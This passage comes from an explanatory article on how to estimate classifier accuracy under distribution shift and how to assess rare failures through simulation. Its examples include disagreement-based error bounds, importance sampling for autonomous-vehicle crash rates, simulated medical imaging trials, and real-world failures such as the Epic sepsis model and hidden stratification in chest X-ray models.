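Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, even with complete knowledge of the old population and of the new inputs, one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions also determine how likely each label is for each new input. This makes estimating accuracy as hard as finding the best classifier. If someone had a method that gave the accuracy of any classifier on the new scans, they could change a classifier's answer for one kind of scan, see whether its accuracy rose, and repeat this until they had learned the best answer for every kind.

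A method that works under covariate shift can therefore fail under label shift, as in the example with the dark spots. A developer who picks a method because it did well on published datasets assumes that the new hospital differs from the old one in the way those datasets did.

### An upper limit from a second model trained to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make their assumption explicit and use it to get an upper limit instead of an estimate. They start from a simple identity:

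new error = old error + (new error − old error)

The part in brackets is how much more often the classifier disagrees with the truth on new cases than on old ones. The truth about the new cases is unknown, so they train a second model, the critic, to take its place. The critic learns to agree with the classifier on old cases and to disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. They assume that the critic's disagreement rises by at least as much as the truth's does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new error is then at most

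old error + (critic's disagreement on new cases − on old cases) + √[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

for n old cases and m new ones. The last term allows for chance, and the proof treats both models as fixed before anyone looks at these cases.

Suppose the taxi company's model mislabels 4% of road users in the first city, and a critic disagrees with it on 2% of road users in the first city and 15% in the second. With 10,000 labelled cases from the first city and 100,000 unlabelled ones from the second, the allowance for chance at 95% confidence is 2.5 points. The upper limit on the model's error rate in the second city is then 4 + (15 − 2) + 2.5 = 19.5%. With only 1,000 labelled cases, the allowance would be 7.8 points, however much the company filmed in the second city.

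The assumption is plausible because the critic, unlike the truth, is trained to make the classifier look bad in the new city. Rosenfeld and Garg also keep the critic simple by restricting it to a linear function of either the features the network already computes or the network's final scores. If no simple rule that fits the old labels would make the classifier look bad in the new city, they consider it more likely that the classifier is good there than that the truth is very complicated. On a range of image datasets, the limit held "effectively 100% of the time", even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few failures all involved one type of learned features. Earlier estimates were accurate on average but usually too optimistic, and the gap grew as true accuracy fell.

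The limit can still be too low if training doesn't find a good critic. Developers can't maximise disagreement directly, so they maximise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that the limit's accuracy depends on how well maximising the surrogate also maximises disagreement. Given enough data, maximising a consistent surrogate would do both.

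Even the best critic could fail to reveal errors on an unfamiliar disease. If the network's features are the same for the disease as for healthy tissue, a critic that labels the new patients ill must also label healthy patients at the old hospital ill. Its disagreement with the network would rise in both places, so the limit would hardly change.

### Results on tissue images, radar and faulty records

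Baek and colleagues also tested networks on Camelyon17, a collection of cancer-tissue images. Networks that were equally accurate on ordinary test images differed widely on the shifted ones. A straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. For the satellite images, it explained over 99% of both. A hospital using the method would have seen, without any labels, that the agreement figures didn't follow a line, so it would have known not to rely on the estimate. It still wouldn't have known the accuracy.

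Confidence-based methods did badly on radar. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in China, made over three days as the sea grew rougher and calmer. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, to tell ships and buoys from reflections off the waves, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. The table shows how far off the estimates were in percentage points, with equal weight given to each range of true error rates so that the many easy recordings don't outweigh the difficult ones.

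| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting by confidence | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Matching to training proportions | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| The same, with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The first three methods mostly underestimated the error rate, especially when the detector was failing badly. The last two, which Zang and colleagues developed, assume that each class is about as common in the new recording as in the training data. If 10% of the training echoes came from ships and buoys and the detector now reports only 2%, at least 8% of its answers must be wrong. The full method compares all the detector's probabilities with the training proportions and finds the smallest total change that would make them match.

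The improvement is large, but it depends on the assumption about proportions. If the share of ships really had fallen to 2%, a perfect detector would appear to make errors. The assumption is reasonable for a fixed radar scanning the same buoys, but much less so for a hospital whose patients come from a different part of town.

Faults in the data cause another kind of error. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers that the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. When the researchers increased the share of inactive customers, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01. They then simulated a database fault that recorded half the customers as inactive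 when many were not. The reweighted estimate was off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 error from assuming that the score hadn't changed.

Reweighting failed because it treated active customers with missing records as if they had stopped listening. A hospital would have the same problem if its software stored unknown ages as zero and the developers gave more weight to newborns.

Leest and colleagues recreate the fault in the old labelled data, reweight for the change in population, and test the model. Across twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, this cut the average error in estimated accuracy to 1.7 points, from 2.6 with reweighting alone and 3.4 with no adjustment. These experiments used tables of data, not images, and the identity of the faults was given as an input. The method can also miss changes that nobody recorded. In a simulated twelve-week run on the streaming data, it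 missed a sharp drop in performance in the week when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled.

Garg and colleagues' tests on photographs and text give the most favourable picture of thresholded confidence. The table shows the average error of each method in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the old data:

| New data | Reweighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
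|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, newly collected photographs | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds within each class | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence gave the best estimates in every row, but it was still off by 11.4 points for kinds of animal absent from training. The radar results are even worse, so its success on ordinary photographs is weak evidence that it would work on scans.

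All these figures are for overall accuracy, which matters little for a rare disease. If one patient in a hundred is ill, missing all of them lowers accuracy by only one point, and even the best result in the table was off by 0.8 points on average. The miss rate depends only on ill patients, and the hospital can't tell which of its unlabelled scans are theirs.

### Checks for the hospital and the taxi company

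The developers can run several methods that rely on different assumptions and compare their estimates. In the example with four hospitals, average confidence and thresholded confidence gave accuracy estimates of 83% and 70% for the blurred scans, and 86.5% and 80% for the new scanner. Each gap is a reason to get labels before using the classifier, though it doesn't show which method is right. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, since both gave 90% for the hospital with the unfamiliar disease.

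If the two hospitals process their scans differently, the team can pass some old labelled scans through the new hospital's software and run the classifier on the results. Any rise in errors comes from the software, because the patients and diagnoses are the same. A new scanner is harder to test this way, because patients would have to come back for another scan.

Labelling even a small random sample of the new cases is worth the effort. Suppose the estimated error rate is 4% and doctors establish the diagnosis for 100 new patients. If the team rejects the estimate when the model makes eight or more errors, it has about a 5% chance of rejecting a correct estimate. If the true error rate is 10%, it has a 79% chance of rejecting the estimate. The team can also use the same labels to correct the estimate by prediction-powered inference. But 100 random patients will include only about one with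 the disease, so the sample is a check on false alarms and gives almost no information about misses.

The hospital may also know from its own records how common the disease is. If doctors there normally diagnose it in 1% of scanned patients and the classifier flags only 0.2%, it must be missing at least 80% of cases, unless the disease has become rarer. If it flags 6%, at least 5% of scanned patients are getting false alarms. A classifier that flags exactly 1% passes this check, although it could be flagging the wrong patients.

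## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A few weeks of filming in the second city will capture hardly any scenes dangerous enough to cause a crash. In a simulator, the taxi company can create thousands of them without hurting anyone, and it knows the right answer in each because its engineers placed every pedestrian. The hospital can do something similar with artificial scans. Either team can use a simulator to discover how its model fails. To estimate how often the model fails, the team must simulate each kind of case as often as it occurs in reality, or correct for the difference in frequency.

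### Why ordinary simulation wastes effort

Engineers first have to decide what counts as a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can prove a driverless car always behaves correctly, because "correct" is too hard to define. For example, running a red light may be correct if the car is escaping an out-of-control truck. The paper instead estimates how often the time to collision falls below a threshold in standard traffic. Time to collision is roughly how long it would take two road users to hit each other if neither changed course or speed.

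Suppose the taxi crashes in one of every million short simulated drives. Ordinary simulation, also called Monte Carlo, draws n drives at random and reports the share that end in a crash. If the true probability is p, the standard error as a fraction of p is

relative error = √[(1 − p) / (np)]

For a relative error of 10%, n has to be about 1 / (0.1² × p), or 100 million drives. About 100 of them would end in a crash, so the company would spend nearly all its computing time on drives without one. Reducing the error takes many more drives. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that a relative error of 1% takes 10 million samples even for an event with a probability of one in 1,000.

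### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for everything random in one drive, such as where the other cars start and when they change lanes. Let P(x) be its probability in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the taxi crashes and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

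The sum on the right is an average over the altered traffic, so the company can estimate it from n altered drives:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Developers use the same kind of weights to adapt recorded cases to a new hospital. Here the engineers can calculate the weights exactly, because they wrote down both sets of probabilities.

In the ideal case, the altered traffic makes every possible crash 10,000 times as likely. The taxi then crashes in one drive in 100, and each crash has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 drives the company sees about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one crash per million drives. The relative error is again about 10%, with 10,000 drives instead of 100 million.

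In theory, the company could do better by simulating only crashes, in proportion to how likely each one is. Every weight would then equal p, so a single drive would give the exact answer. But as *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes, this requires knowing p already.

Long drives are a problem because a drive's weight is the product of one ratio for each decision the other drivers make. If 100 independent ratios each average 1 with a variance of 0.1, the variance of their product is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or nearly 14,000. A handful of drives would then dominate the estimate. Altering only a few decisions is safer, because the ratio is exactly 1 for every decision left as it is in ordinary traffic.

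### A precise estimate that is wrong

Suppose the taxi can crash in two ways. It sometimes hits a car that cuts in front of it, and sometimes a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The engineers think only of the cars, so they fill the simulator with aggressive lane changes and move half the driving to roads without pedestrians.

| | Cars cutting in | Hidden pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
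| Probability in ordinary traffic | 4 in 10 million | 6 in 10 million |
| Probability in altered traffic | 1 in 100 | 3 in 10 million |
| Weight of each crash | 0.00004 | 2 |
| Expected crashes in 10,000 drives | 100 | 0.003 |

In 99.7% of such tests, no pedestrian crash occurs, and the company reports a crash rate of 4 in 10 million with a standard error of about 10%, when the true rate is 10 in 10 million. In the other 0.3%, a single pedestrian crash pushes the estimate to about 200 times the true rate. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all tests is correct, but a company that runs the test once will almost always get an estimate that is too low. It would need over three million drives to expect one pedestrian crash. If the engineers had removed pedestrians altogether, the estimate would be too low however many drives they ran.

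Another method, splitting, does not require engineers to guess which situations are dangerous. The simulator runs ordinary drives, keeps those that come closest to a crash, restarts many copies from those points, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If one drive in ten passes at each of six thresholds, the last of which is a crash, the crash probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, about 32,000 drives would give a relative error of 10%. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) measures closeness by how nearly a car has broken a formally written traffic rule. In its experiments, splitting did better than ordinary simulation and importance sampling. However, splitting needs failures that develop gradually, and a taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian may give no sign of danger until very late.

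### Finding a failure is easier than estimating its frequency

Many simulation tools only look for failures. An optimiser changes the weather, the road layout or the movements of other cars until the tested car crashes. With reinforcement learning, engineers reward a program for each failure, and the program learns by trial and error which changes cause failures. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that learned to create dense fog. The fog disabled the car's perception, and the car stopped mid-drive.

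That is useful to developers, but they can't infer from it how often fog will stop the car on real streets. The program also gains little by searching for other failures once it has found the fog. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out that efficient estimation, unlike maximising a reward, often requires sampling from several separate kinds of failure.

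Some failures that a search finds would hardly ever happen in practice. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave a neural network control of the eight cars nearest to the tested one and rewarded it for every crash. In one result, three cars worked together to surround the tested car. Real drivers rarely do this, so the crash might add almost nothing to the true crash rate. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that the model is safe, since it may have missed the scenarios where the model fails.

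### Feng and colleagues' accelerated test

The main aim of that study, which appeared in *Nature*, was to estimate crash rates. It combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling:

1. Build ordinary traffic from recorded driving. Every tenth of a second, each car has a probability of changing lane, and of each of 31 levels of braking or acceleration.
2. Calculate how likely the tested car is to crash within the next second or so. Ignore the moments when the other cars' actions make no real difference to this, which were more than 99% of the total.
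3. At each remaining moment, pick the most dangerous nearby car and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network decides how probable that manoeuvre should be. All other behaviour follows the recorded patterns.
4. Train the network to keep the variance of the estimate low, by penalising it for crashes with large weights.
5. Run the tests and weight each crash.

The table gives the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate.

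| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

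On the two-lane highway, the altered traffic raised the crash rate from about one in six million tests to one in 311. About 9,300 tests would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, but the weights were unequal, so ten times as many were needed.

Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the results within the precision of the tests. This is a good check of the method, though the ordinary tests would have contained only about 37 crashes.

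An earlier version of their training failed in the way the pedestrian example illustrates. When they trained the network only on traffic it had generated, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. If the network never attempts a dangerous manoeuvre, its training data contain no examples of the crashes that manoeuvre causes. Training can even make the network avoid crashes that are hard to weight. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that attempted the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

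Only the two test-track experiments used a real vehicle, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware. The road, steering and brakes were real, but the surrounding cars were simulated. The Lincoln received their positions by radio, so its cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) did not have to detect them. The experiments therefore left out detection errors, one of the most likely causes of a crash for the taxi company. They also used a simpler traffic model, because the full one would have required about 10,000 laps, so the very large speed-ups apply to simplified traffic. The study modelled only roads and moving vehicles.

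Without retraining, the same altered traffic still reduced the number of tests for a different driving model by a factor of about 1,000. This suggests a company could reuse the traffic after a software update, though the update may introduce weaknesses that the old traffic doesn't expose.

### Learned world simulators

More recent simulators can also test perception. Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes, and produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written prompt, move other road users, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. The system can also convert dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

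NVIDIA has a similar system called OmniDreams. If a recorded car drove straight on, OmniDreams can generate what its cameras would have seen had it turned right. A simulator that only reconstructs recorded scenes works poorly when the car strays far from its original path.

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) builds on the reinforcement-learning approach. Crashes are often too rare to teach a learning program much, so the paper uses risk fields to give the program continuous guidance about danger.

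Waymo can't calculate an importance weight for a generated elephant, because the elephant's probability is unknown. Its announcement gives no event frequencies and no figures comparing simulated failure rates with real ones. Waymo can use a generated scene to test whether its car copes with snow on a palm-lined street. To turn many such results into a crash rate, it needs other data on how often each condition occurs, and has to assume that the generated scenes are typical of real ones in that condition.

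### From near misses to crash rates

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and engineers can collect them from simulated or real driving. But *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that counting near misses does not by itself show how likely a crash is. Engineers can use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to extrapolate from near misses to the likelihood of a crash.

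*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses a version called peaks over threshold. The analyst keeps every encounter with a time to collision below some threshold u, and fits a curve to how far below u these encounters go. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero. With the usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that a near miss is a crash is

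(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where the scale σ describes how far below the threshold near misses typically go, and the shape ξ how quickly the more extreme ones become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

Suppose the taxi fleet has 10,000 near misses below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.2 seconds. The predicted number of crashes depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0 |
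| −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 37 |

The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of near misses. It is about 0.01 with 10,000 near misses but 0.1 with 100, which would be too few to distinguish between no crashes and dozens.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies a related method to data from Waymo's sensors. It uses the lowest time to collision for each pair of vehicles to estimate the risk over about the next three seconds. It cites a recommended minimum of 30 extreme events, which may be enough to fit a curve but is very few for extrapolating to a crash.

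The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are extreme near misses with the same causes. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong build a minimal causal model of near misses and crashes in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* to work out how the two are related. For the taxis, the main worry is perception. Most near misses might involve a car that sees a cyclist and brakes late, while most serious crashes involve one that never sees the cyclist. If so, data on late braking would not reveal the rate of those crashes, however much was collected.

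To test this assumption, the company can sort its near misses and any crashes by cause. Some kinds of near miss are more likely than others to end in a crash, so the proportions don't have to match. But if eight of 20 minor crashes involved an undetected road user, and almost none of the near misses did, the company needs a separate estimate for detection failures. It can also fit the curve to near misses from some streets and check whether the curve predicts the number of minor crashes on others. Accurate predictions of minor crashes would still be only indirect evidence about deaths.

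### Simulated patients and synthetic scans

Medical researchers have compared whole simulated trials with real ones. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) at the US Food and Drug Administration simulated a trial of tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image, and ordinary mammography, which produces a flat one. They generated 2,986 virtual patients, inserted lesions in about two thirds of them, simulated the X-rays, and had 30 computer programs read the images. The computation took about two weeks. The real trial, with 326 women and 31 radiologists, had taken about four years.

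The table shows the results as AUC, where higher is better.

| | Simulated trial | Real trial |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| Tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Gain for masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Gain for microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits) | +0.027 | −0.047 |

Badano and colleagues consider the two trials consistent because both favoured tomosynthesis overall and showed a larger gain for masses. The overall results do agree, but the gains for microcalcifications have opposite signs and differ by 0.074, about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference. The simulated readers were also too accurate with both kinds of image, even though the researchers had adjusted the lesions to bring mammography close to published results. One likely reason is that the programs were given the locations to examine, while radiologists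 had to search.

A simulated lung-screening trial also had mixed success, closely matching real results for CT but not for chest X-rays. In *Virtual Lung Screening Trial (VLST)*, Tushar, Vancoillie and colleagues (2024) compared results from 294 virtual patients with those of the US National Lung Screening Trial. When they set the CT reader to find 94% of cases, as in the real trial, it correctly cleared 73% of patients without cancer, against 73.4% in the real trial. For chest X-rays, with 74% of cases found, the simulation correctly cleared 65%, against 91.3% in the real trial.

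Synthetic scans can also help a hospital choose between classifiers. In *Synthetic CT as a First Safeguard for Choosing Medical VLMs*, Tushar and Rubin (2026) tested five visual question-answering models on 85,021 synthetic and 26,085 real slices of lung scans. For detecting a nodule and estimating its size, the models' rankings on synthetic and real scans had a correlation of 0.98. For identifying which lobe of the lung contained the nodule, the correlation was 0.80, and the model that did best on synthetic scans was never the best on real ones.

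They could investigate why, because the dataset included copies of the same nodule in different patients' scans. Accuracy on presence and size depended mostly on the nodule, while accuracy on the lobe depended more on the surrounding scan.

The synthetic nodules came from the same collections as the real test scans, which could have inflated the agreement. Tushar and Rubin therefore removed the nodules from one collection at a time and tested on that collection. The model that scored best on synthetic nodules also scored best on real ones in 26 of 28 comparisons for presence and 19 of 28 for size, but in none for the lobe. Even the best model was poor at detection. Without a marker drawn around the nodule, its average accuracy over slices with and without a nodule was 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

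For a rare disease, the shortage of patients limits the simulator too. The hospital could generate 10,000 scans from its 60 diseased patients, but those scans would be variations on 60 cases. If none of those patients has a particular form of the disease, it will probably be missing from the synthetic scans as well.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

The confidence interval from a simulation covers only the random variation between simulated runs. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Simulated traffic can differ from real traffic by much more than that. Feng and colleagues had to replace the standard driver models in the traffic simulator SUMO because the designers had made those models crash-free. A company that overlooked this could have simulated billions of miles without any of the surrounding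 drivers making a serious mistake.

The most direct check is for the hospital to make a synthetic version of each real test scan in the simulator and count how often the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. It could then add the average difference to the simulated error rate, as in prediction-powered inference. But suppose the classifier misses 2% of 5,000 synthetic patients, and gets all 20 real test patients and their synthetic copies right. It could still miss up to 13.9% of real patients whose synthetic copies it gets right. The upper limit on the miss rate is then about 16%, which is higher than the 13.9% limit from the 20 real patients alone.

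The taxi company can do better if it accepts a stronger assumption, that the simulator is wrong by the same factor for crashes as for more frequent events. Suppose the simulator predicts 32 serious near misses over the distance the fleet has driven, and the fleet actually had 40. The company would multiply its simulated crash rate by 40/32, or 1.25. If that rate was one per million miles with a standard error of 10%, the calculation is:

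| | Best estimate | Upper limit at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crashes per million miles | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Real near misses divided by simulated ones | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| Real crashes per million miles | 1.25 | 2.04 (at 95% confidence) |

The last limit is the product of the two above it. Each of those two can fail 2.5% of the time, so the product fails at most 5% of the time. Most of the added uncertainty comes from having only 40 real near misses, so running the simulator for longer would barely reduce it.

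The lung trial shows how the assumption can fail. On CT, the simulated and real shares of correctly cleared patients differed by less than half a percentage point. Applying that gap to chest X-rays would have given an error of about 26 percentage points. The company should therefore compare simulation with reality separately for each kind of failure, and use a wider margin for kinds that it can't check. For example, if it believes that the factor for crashes could be up to twice the factor for near misses, the upper limit rises to about 4.1 per million miles.

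Some conditions will be missing from the simulator, and these need real-world evidence. Suppose the company wants to claim fewer than two crashes per million miles, the simulator covers 90% of its driving, and the corrected rate there is one per million. The claim holds only if the rate in the other 10% is below (2 − 0.9)/0.1, or 11 per million miles. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 270,000 crash-free miles in those conditions.

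## What goes wrong when these measures are relied on alone

Suppose the hospital releases its classifier without a held-out test because the classifier has high Bayesian evidence, a low certificate and well-calibrated confidence on the hospital's own patients. Studies of similar systems show several ways it could still perform badly. Most developers of those systems had ordinary labelled test data, so a held-out test can miss such failures too.

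### A different population, or a different definition of the disease

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Using data from three sites, Epic reported a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model's AUC. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

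Differences between the patient groups may explain only part of the gap. One of the researchers accepted in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one.

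The Michigan result is consistent with *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, which reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from studies with a total cohort of 922,754. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

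Measures that rely on the old labels can't detect a change in how the outcome is defined. For a sepsis model trained on billing codes, cross-validation, model evidence and certificates would all assess how well the model predicts those codes. Label-free estimates would fail too, because unlabelled patient records don't show which definition of sepsis a hospital's doctors use. Detecting the problem requires comparing the model's scores with diagnoses made under the new hospital's definition.

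Epic released a second version in 2022 that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
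|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version ran silently alongside the new one and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, but each site had tuned it on local patients, so these results don't show how well it would work without local data. The alert threshold doesn't transfer between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. As Epic recommends, the study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total.

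The population can also change while the definition stays the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, studied 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only about 1% of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

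The network could use the hospital system as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data, and networks could tell which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. When Zech and colleagues trained on samples with equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. Developers can look for this shortcut without new diagnoses by training a network to recognise the hospital and comparing how common the disease is at each one. If the network succeeds and the rates differ, the classifier may be using the hospital as a clue.

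### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two classifiers can have the same test score but behave differently in a new place. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training population. Minor choices, such as the random starting parameters, then determine which model the developers get.

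Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on a standard set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from training. The networks' AUCs varied more on the new camera. After allowing for the extra variability expected from a smaller test set, the researchers put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 0.7%. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

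A similar experiment with ten skin classifiers is less convincing. Accuracy on one skin type varied more between the classifiers than sampling noise would suggest (p = 0.03). But D'Amour and colleagues, who call the analysis exploratory, tested four skin types, so at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

Underspecification means that candidate models can get the same score on a measure but behave differently in use. This is a problem for held-out tests, and probably for model evidence and certificates too. If the team retrains the classifier after adding a few patients, its overall figures may stay the same while its behaviour on a new scanner changes.

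Disagreement between networks can reveal the problem without labels. D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of a standard image network that differed only in their random start. Pairs of copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs of certain objects, and on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. The hospital could run the same comparison on unlabelled scans from a new scanner. A sharp rise in disagreement would be a reason to collect labels, although it wouldn't show which network to keep.

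### Good averages over bad subgroups

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can kill if nobody treats it. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set:

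| | AUC |
|---|---|
| All pneumothorax cases | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

In the test set, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a chest drain. The network therefore did worse on patients who still needed treatment than on those whom doctors had already treated.

The paper calls this hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabelled groups. It also happens without a shortcut like the drain. A network for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed about four of the 38, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 22%.

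Any measure that averages over patients can hide poor performance on a rare form of a disease. If a hospital's classifier detects 98% of ordinary cases but only 50% of a rare form that makes up 5% of all cases, it detects 95.6% overall. Uncertainty scores would help only if the classifier were less confident about the rare form.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label them in the test set, or a radiologist can look for patterns in the errors, as with the drains. A program can also sort the scans into clusters by the network's internal features and compare their error rates. When the team did this for pneumothorax, 17% of the scans in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error one. The same method failed to separate the known groups in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing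 Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so its features may not record the difference that causes the errors.

All three methods need labels to measure the error rate in each group. Hospitals may also lack the patient or scanner records needed to define the groups, which *Beyond Metadata* (2026) treats as a central obstacle.

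### An interaction the designers did not foresee

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after one drove around a stopped school bus that had its stop arm out. Given the mileage, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

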